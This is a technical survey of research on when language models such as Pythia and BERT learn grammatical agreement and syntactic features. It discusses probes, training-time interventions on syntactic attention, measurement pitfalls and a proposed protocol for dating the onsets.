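The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, reused six of the ambiguous tasks. Its organisers also tested RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The table gives linguistic bias scores for all six tasks together and for three of them. ELC-BERT won the 100-million-word track, and OPT-125M was the best of the organisers' own small models.

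| Model | Average of six tasks | "-ing" main verb or "the" present | "-ing" main verb or "the" before "a" | "Eager" construction or "the" present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.96 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.46 |
| ELC-BERT | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| OPT-125M | −0.39 | −0.76 | −0.99 | 0.35 |

Llama 2 was trained on far more text than RoBERTa-base but still leaned towards surface features on average. ELC-BERT, trained on only 100 million words, leaned slightly towards syntactic features. More text alone does not guarantee a preference for syntax. The averages also hide nearly opposite preferences on individual tasks.

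RoBERTa-base also scored −0.95 on the task that sets the main verb's form against the presence of "the". In the 2020 study, the same model usually chose the linguistic feature when "the" was the competing cue. The organisers caution against comparing the two sets of scores because they removed sentences containing words that were rare in the competition's training text. Still, such a large reversal suggests the measured preference depends heavily on the test sentences or fine-tuning details. Entrants could also choose their own fine-tuning settings, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

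Chance differences between training runs also affect which rule a model uses. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes transformers trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move", but no training question distinguished them. Across 80 random seeds for each setting, the models' use of the main-clause rule clustered around two separate levels.

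If half of all runs learn one rule and half learn the other, three runs will all learn the same rule a quarter of the time. The 2020 study used only three models per amount of data, so its results could give a misleading impression of a consistent preference.

### Does ease of extraction predict the preference?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether probing can predict which feature a model will adopt. They fine-tuned models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, every grammatical training sentence also had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A model could learn agreement or just check whether that noun was singular. Counterexamples included "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman", which is ungrammatical despite the singular noun.

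They measured how easily a model can extract a feature using description length, the quantity behind Voita and Titov's codelength. A classifier learns the feature from a growing set of examples, and at each stage its predictions encode the next batch of labels. The total number of bits is small if the classifier quickly becomes accurate. Their main measure compares the two features:

relative extractability = description length of the surface feature / description length of the syntactic feature

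A value above 1 means the syntactic feature is easier to extract. For each of 20 pairs of features, the researchers also found the smallest share of counterexamples the fine-tuned model needed to judge sentences almost perfectly. The table gives the rank correlations between this share and three measures of extractability. T5 is a language model from Google.

| Model | Relative extractability | Description length of the syntactic feature | Description length of the surface feature |
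|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The easier the syntactic feature was to extract compared with the surface feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to adopt it. When the syntactic feature was clearly easier to extract, they needed none. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

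For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the surface feature's description length predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did, while the syntactic feature's description length predicted almost nothing. With only 20 pairs, correlations weaker than about 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero, so these differences are imprecise. But they suggest why a probe curve for syntax alone is a poor guide to preference. As training makes a syntactic feature easier to extract, it may also make a competing surface feature easier to extract.

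The correlation may also be less surprising than it looks. Lovering and colleagues let the classifier update all the model's weights, so the description length measures how fast the model learns a feature during fine-tuning. A model would naturally tend to adopt the feature it learns faster. A linear probe on frozen hidden states might predict the preference less well. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes the preference, and suggest changing extractability through an additional stage of training.

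### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened on BERT's pretraining. They studied attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They measured this syntactic attention with the unlabeled attachment score, which is how often the strongest attention weight connects a word to the word it depends on, using the best head for each type of relation.

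In ordinary training, this score jumped at around step 20,000. Accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP rose sharply soon afterwards. The order suggests that the heads help the model learn grammar, but across 25 finished BERT models with different random seeds, the attachment score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. The researchers therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

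L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is BERT's usual error in predicting hidden words, and the sum covers all pairs of words in a grammatical relation. For each pair,

γ(x_i, x_j) = largest attention weight from i to j + largest attention weight from j to i

where each maximum is over all heads and layers. Suppose the strongest weight between "keys" and "are" is 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The pair then adds 0.9λ to the loss. If λ is positive, training pushes such weights down, and if it is negative, training pushes them up.

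Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention throughout training, suppressed it throughout, or suppressed it with λ = 0.001 up to a chosen step and then set λ to 0. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors for BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Word-prediction loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
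| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

Suppression throughout training lowered grammatical accuracy by 7 points at step 100,000 and by 13 at step 300,000. Both differences are slightly under two standard errors, so these runs provide moderate evidence. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) strengthens it by showing that the same kind of penalty also lowered the attachment score and BLiMP accuracy in two-layer GPT-2 models.

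Encouraging syntactic attention made word prediction much worse without clearly improving grammar. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved word prediction at step 100,000, but the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. Under suppression, the loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, apparently because the model had found another way to predict words. Chen and colleagues think it relied more on distant words and less on local structure. When they lifted the penalty before this change, syntactic attention still appeared, sometimes earlier than usual. After much longer suppression, the attachment score no longer jumped. The models did worst when the penalty ended during the change.

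### Needed for learning or used now

Intervening on a checkpoint tests whether the model's computation at that point depends on a component, while suppressing the component during training tests whether the model can learn as well without it. Ideally, the two tests together would distinguish four cases.

| Removing the component from a checkpoint | Suppressing it during training | Likely interpretation |
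|---|---|---|
| harms grammar | harms grammar | The model uses it now and found no equal substitute |
| no effect | harms grammar | It helped the model learn but is no longer in use |
| harms grammar | no effect | The model uses it now but could have learned another way |
| no effect | no effect | It is a by-product, or the model has a substitute |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training does not by itself separate the first two cases. Chen and colleagues' suppressed models lacked this attention both during training and when they were tested on grammar, so either absence could explain the low scores.

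The runs that blocked syntactic attention for only part of training are more informative. When the block was lifted after the change in strategy, models did not show the usual jump in syntactic attention, yet Chen and colleagues report only limited damage to their overall quality. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the abilities involved. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that syntactic attention normally helps BERT learn grammar and that blocking it throughout training is harmful.

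Aoyama and Wilcox compared the two kinds of test directly, although they measured how well a model's predictions match human reading times. This match usually gets worse after specialised attention heads appear. When they removed single heads from checkpoints around that point, some specialised heads had a strong effect on the match, but no correlation between how specialised a head was and the effect of removing it remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Suppressing syntactic attention during training, however, tended to leave the final model with a better match. Experiments on checkpoints alone would not have shown this influence on later learning.

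The penalty may also affect more than syntax. Grammatically related words are often close together, and Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. This broader change could explain part of the loss of grammatical accuracy. They acknowledge that a closely related factor might be responsible. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help rule this out.

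### Training time and amount of text

Chen and colleagues date the jump in syntactic attention by training step, but a model at a later step has usually also trained on more text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and measuring each at the checkpoint that best predicted hidden words in new text. The attachment score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. The jump during an ordinary run may therefore partly reflect the amount of text the model has trained on, not just the number of updates.

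They also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically and found that its heads learn strong features from little data but need more data for weaker ones. With too little data, the heads can start to differ from one another by fitting noise in the sample rather than any real feature. Different attention patterns alone are therefore not evidence that the heads have learned anything that helps on new examples.

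## What can go wrong when the start of use is dated from early checkpoints?

Researchers developed most probes and interventions on fully trained models, which nearly always choose the right verb and whose representations have mostly stopped changing. Neither is true of a Pythia model at step 256, so the same procedure can return zero or a very large number for reasons that have little to do with syntax.

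### No agreement to damage

Suppose that at an early checkpoint, score(are) − score(is) is −1.6 after plural subjects and −2.4 after singular ones. The model always produces "is", so it gets half of a balanced set right. An edit that completely removes the subject's number moves both values to −2.0, but the model still always produces "is" and its accuracy stays at 50%. Accuracy was already at chance, so the edit could not lower it, which statisticians call a floor effect.

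The change does show up in the scores. The agreement gap of Yao and colleagues, which is the average preference for the right verb, falls from (2.4 − 1.6) / 2 = 0.4 before the edit to 0 after it. The constant lean towards "is" cancels out of this average because it raises the preference with singular subjects as much as it lowers it with plural ones.

Necessity expresses this loss as a percentage of the original gap, so it is unreliable when that gap is small. If the gap is only 0.02 and the measured gap after the edit can be off by 0.03 in either direction, an edit with no effect could yield a necessity of 150% or −150%. This problem affects the checkpoints just before agreement appears, so a curve of necessity lacks a reliable baseline. At those checkpoints it is better to report the gap itself with its margin of error, which at least puts an upper bound on how much the subject's number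 could have affected the verb.

### Effects that grow with the scores

A model's preferences usually become stronger during training, and an edit that reverses them changes the scores more. In this invented example, the same edit changes a plural subject's number to singular at two checkpoints.

| score(are) − score(is) | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 0.4 | 4 |
| Singular subject | −0.4 | −4 |
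| Plural subject after the edit | −0.2 | −2 |
| Change caused by the edit | 0.6 | 6 |
| Change as a share of the natural difference | 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% | 6 / 8 = 75% |

The edit reverses the same share of the preference at both checkpoints, but its raw effect is ten times as large at the later one. A researcher who required a raw effect of at least 1 would date the start of use to the later checkpoint, even though only the scores had grown.

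Measures of single components can mislead similarly. Yao and colleagues estimated how much each neuron at the subject supports the right verb in Pythia-1B. The largest estimate was 0.05 at step 2,000, 0.22 at step 5,000 and 0.40 at the end of training. A threshold of 0.1 would date the start of use after step 2,000, although the model already got 99% of pairs right at that step. The agreement gap rose only from 3.21 at step 2,000 to 3.48 at the end, so the estimates probably grew because support for the right verb became concentrated in fewer neurons.

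Dividing by the natural preference has a drawback of its own, since it can hide a change of sign. One example is the edit at the repeated name by Dahiya and Blondin, which helped Pythia-160M at step 2,000 and harmed it at the end of training. For these two checkpoints, the necessity formula gives

(−0.75 − 0.20) / (−0.75) = 127%

(3.79 + 0.33) / 3.79 = 109%

The two percentages are similar, so a normalised effect needs the sign and size of the original preference beside it.

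### When the direction turns

A probe curve can come from a frozen probe, fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, or from a probe refitted at each checkpoint. The two can differ a lot if the direction that encodes number changes. Suppose a model encodes number as +1 or −1 along some direction, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate. A probe whose direction is at angle φ to the model's has an accuracy of

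Φ(cos φ / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 98% at 0°, 84% at 60° and 50% at 90°. If the encoding turns by 90° during training, the frozen probe falls to chance and the refitted one stays at 98%. The number is just as easy to decode as before, so the frozen probe suggests a loss that did not happen. The refitted probe hides a change that may matter, because a later layer that still reads the old direction would no longer receive the number.

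Such turning is common early in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) refitted probes for seven linguistic tasks, including part of speech and dependency relations, and measured the angle between the probes from successive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°. The angle also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are and on chance differences between two fits, so it is not a clean measure of the rate of rotation. Still, the encoding seems least stable when agreement appears.

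Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with a refitted one on their name-and-item task as a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding problems. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, and the refitted probe's from 86.4% to 79.2%. Refitting thus recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They don't attribute that half to rotation alone, and other changes in the states could also make an old probe fit badly.

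Likewise, an edit along a direction fitted on the finished model tests only whether an early checkpoint uses grammatical number in its final form. If the edit has no effect, the checkpoint may still be using number encoded along another direction. Fitting a direction at every checkpoint and testing it at all the other checkpoints would show both when number becomes available and when its encoding stops changing.

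### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Researchers often report the best layer at each checkpoint. If they use the test sentences to pick it, the estimated onset will tend to be too early. Suppose a model has 16 layers, as Pythia-1B does, and none of them contains any information about grammatical number. With 100 test sentences, each layer's probe scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 16 would average about 59%, and there would be a 37% chance that at least one reached 60%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but each extra checkpoint is another opportunity for a false onset.

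Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older plots for this reason. Dahiya and Blondin chose the layers for each model size in advance and used the same ones throughout training. They also repeated the early edit in four separate groups of layers in another 160M model, and it improved the preference in all four. Measuring at a fixed layer can still date the onset too late if the information first appears in another layer, so it also helps to show the curves for all layers.

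### Right verbs from simple habits

A model can also produce the correct verb without using agreement. Michaelov and Arnett's study of agreement attraction found that small Pythia models first favour "is" and later choose the verb that matches the nearest noun. An average score can conceal these strategies. The table gives the results that three pure strategies would produce.

| Phrase before the verb | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
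|---|---|---|---|
| the key | right | right | right |
| the keys | wrong | right | right |
| the key to the cabinet | right | right | right |
| the key to the cabinets | right | wrong | right |
| the keys to the cabinet | wrong | wrong | right |
| the keys to the cabinets | wrong | right | right |
| Average | 50% | 67% | 100% |

Moving from the first strategy to the second raises the average by 17 points, although neither distinguishes the subject from other nouns. In the real models, average accuracy changed little until steps 256 to 512. By then, the shift to the nearest noun had already begun.

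The first habit is to favour the more frequent form of a verb. In the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, "is" occurs 2.5 times as often as "are". For most other verbs, the plural form is more frequent because it is also the bare form. "Know" is about 12 times as common as "knows", and the models initially preferred such plural forms. An early model may therefore favour both singular "is" and plural "know" after the same phrase, which would be inconsistent if it were judging the subject's number. Testing both kinds of verb is an easy way to distinguish a frequency habit from agreement.

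Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. They present the study as exploratory and leave open whether the models work like tables of word sequences. One of their checks also shows that the scoring rule can change which verb form scores higher. Some singular verbs, such as "admires", take two tokens, while "admire" takes one. By total log-probability, the one-token plural scored higher at first. By average log-probability per token, the two-token singular scored higher at all but the earliest checkpoints. Verbs with one token in both forms avoid this problem.

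Researchers can also misread the results of an intervention when a model relies on a habit such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. In "the keys", the subject is also the nearest noun, so changing its number will change the verb whether the model follows the subject or the nearest noun. In "the keys to the cabinet", researchers can change the number of "keys" and "cabinet" separately. If the model follows the subject, changing "keys" should affect the verb, and changing "cabinet" should hardly affect it.

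### Widely spaced checkpoints and single runs

An onset can only be dated to an interval, from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one above it. For agreement in Pythia, that interval is often 488 steps long, and after step 1,000 it is at least 1,000 steps. To follow the dip in the name task more closely, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, retrained the 160M model and saved it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850 in the retrained model and at step 2,000 among the official model's public checkpoints.

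Coarse spacing may not explain the whole difference, because these are two separate runs. Their prediction errors differed by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on, so the runs were least alike in the early period that matters for dating. But the dip itself also occurred in all nine further runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested at this size.

Leaving out early checkpoints can hide a stage of learning. He et al. found that 24% of the features in their dictionary for Pythia-1B's readout peaked early and then faded. When they fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the figure was 0.02%.

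The extra runs come from PolyPythias, as do nearly all the repeated Pythia runs in the agreement studies. Runs of the same model size share all settings except their starting weights and the order of the training text. van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores followed much the same course in every run of a given size, starting to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000, which is reassuring for broad dates. Individual answers to multiple-choice science questions were less consistent. Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. An onset based on a few sentences may therefore vary more between runs than one based on hundreds.

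All ten 410M runs that Yao and colleagues studied learned agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, but this could still happen by chance if some runs fall outside that window. If only 74% of all possible runs learned it in that window, ten out of ten would do so about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). PolyPythias has no models above 410 million parameters, so a date for Pythia-1B or Pythia-6.9B usually comes from one run.

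### Checkpoints that are copies

A date is unreliable if the checkpoint files do not contain the weights indicated by their labels. Li (2026) audited the public files for Pythia-2.8B in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* and found five releases. Each had a standard version, trained on the whole Pile, and a deduplicated version, meant to be trained on a copy without repeated documents. The first two releases had no noticeable faults. In the third, every checkpoint of both versions was a copy of a final checkpoint from the earlier releases. In the fourth, all the standard checkpoints were identical to one another.

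The fifth release, "pythia-2.8b", has a more confusing fault. It stores the standard weights in several file formats. In two of them, every step label again leads to the same weights. In another, which splits the weights over several files, each step contains the deduplicated model's weights for that step. Depending on which format the software loads, a researcher would get either a flat curve or a plausible curve for the wrong model. Li wrote that EleutherAI was repairing the files.

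If a model's checkpoints all have identical weights, every measure has its final value at step 0, so grammatical number would seem decodable, expressed and used before training. Xun found this fault in the 2.8B model by computing a hash of the weights at every checkpoint and requiring all the hashes to be different. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and identical contents always give the same code. Xun switched to an intact version of the model before collecting any results. Ravulapalli and Chadha left the model out because of the duplicates.

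Finding the split files requires also comparing their hashes with those of the deduplicated model. Their contents change from step to step, so comparing hashes within one model would not reveal them. Another quick test is to check the prediction error at step 0. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over about 50,000 tokens has an error of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, far above that of a trained model.

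### A workable protocol

He and colleagues recommend measuring the probe and the model's own choice on the same states. Adding an intervention on the same sentences gives all three onsets. The sentences should include every combination of singular and plural for the subject and the second noun, with test nouns that played no part in fitting the probe or the edit. After the hash check, a researcher would take these measurements at each checkpoint:

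1. Fit a linear probe for the subject's number, at a layer chosen on separate sentences. Run the same probe on the step-0 network and on random labels, and fit a classifier to the words alone.
2. Record how often the model scores the right verb higher, separately for each kind of phrase. Record the natural difference too, which is how far score(are) − score(is) moves when the subject changes from singular to plural.
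3. Fit a direction for the subject's number and carry out interchanges along it, at the subject or between the subject and the verb. Divide the resulting change in score(are) − score(is) by the natural difference, as the sufficiency formula does.

4. Repeat the interchange along random directions, with edits of the same size. Then, as an arbitrary-label control, fit another direction to switch between two words unrelated to number, such as "soon" and "blue", and divide its effect by the same natural difference.

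In the invented results below, the probe and verb columns cover only phrases with an attractor. The number in brackets is the probe's highest baseline. All percentages have a margin of error of about 5 points.

| Step | Probe | Right verb | Natural difference | Interchange | Random directions | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% (51%) | 50% | 0.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
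| 256 | 59% (52%) | 50% | 0.05 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 512 | 84% (53%) | 42% | 0.40 | 30% | 3% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 93% (53%) | 55% | 1.50 | 62% | 2% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 96% (54%) | 86% | 3.10 | 70% | 2% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 96% (53%) | 91% | 3.60 | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| 4,000 | 97% (54%) | 92% | 3.80 | 73% | 2% | 15% |

The thresholds have to be set in advance. Here, the probe must beat its best baseline by at least 10 points, the model must choose the right verb in at least 60% of cases, and the interchange must beat the stronger control by at least 25 points. Each measure must meet its threshold at three successive checkpoints, a rule that He and colleagues use to date the appearance of word categories in the readout.

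Grammatical number becomes decodable between steps 256 and 512. The model starts using it between steps 512 and 1,000 and starts expressing it between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Either delay could therefore be close to zero, but the delay from decodability to use could also be as long as 744 steps, and the delay from use to expression as long as 1,488.

The 30% interchange effect at step 512 is little evidence of use, because arbitrary labels give 24%. Given the 6-point difference, the model may still have used number weakly at that checkpoint. At step 256, the natural difference is too small to divide by. If its margin of error is 0.06, the subject's number shifted the score difference by at most 0.11, which changes the odds between the two verbs by no more than 12%. Any earlier use of number for this choice was therefore slight, but the model could have used it to predict other words.

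The order of use and expression also depends on the thresholds. If the interchange had to exceed its controls by 50 points instead of 25, use would begin between steps 1,000 and 2,000, in the same interval as expression. Repeating the measurements on other runs may widen the intervals further. If use starts between steps 512 and 1,000 in four of five runs and between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in the fifth, the interval to report for this model size is steps 512 to 2,000.
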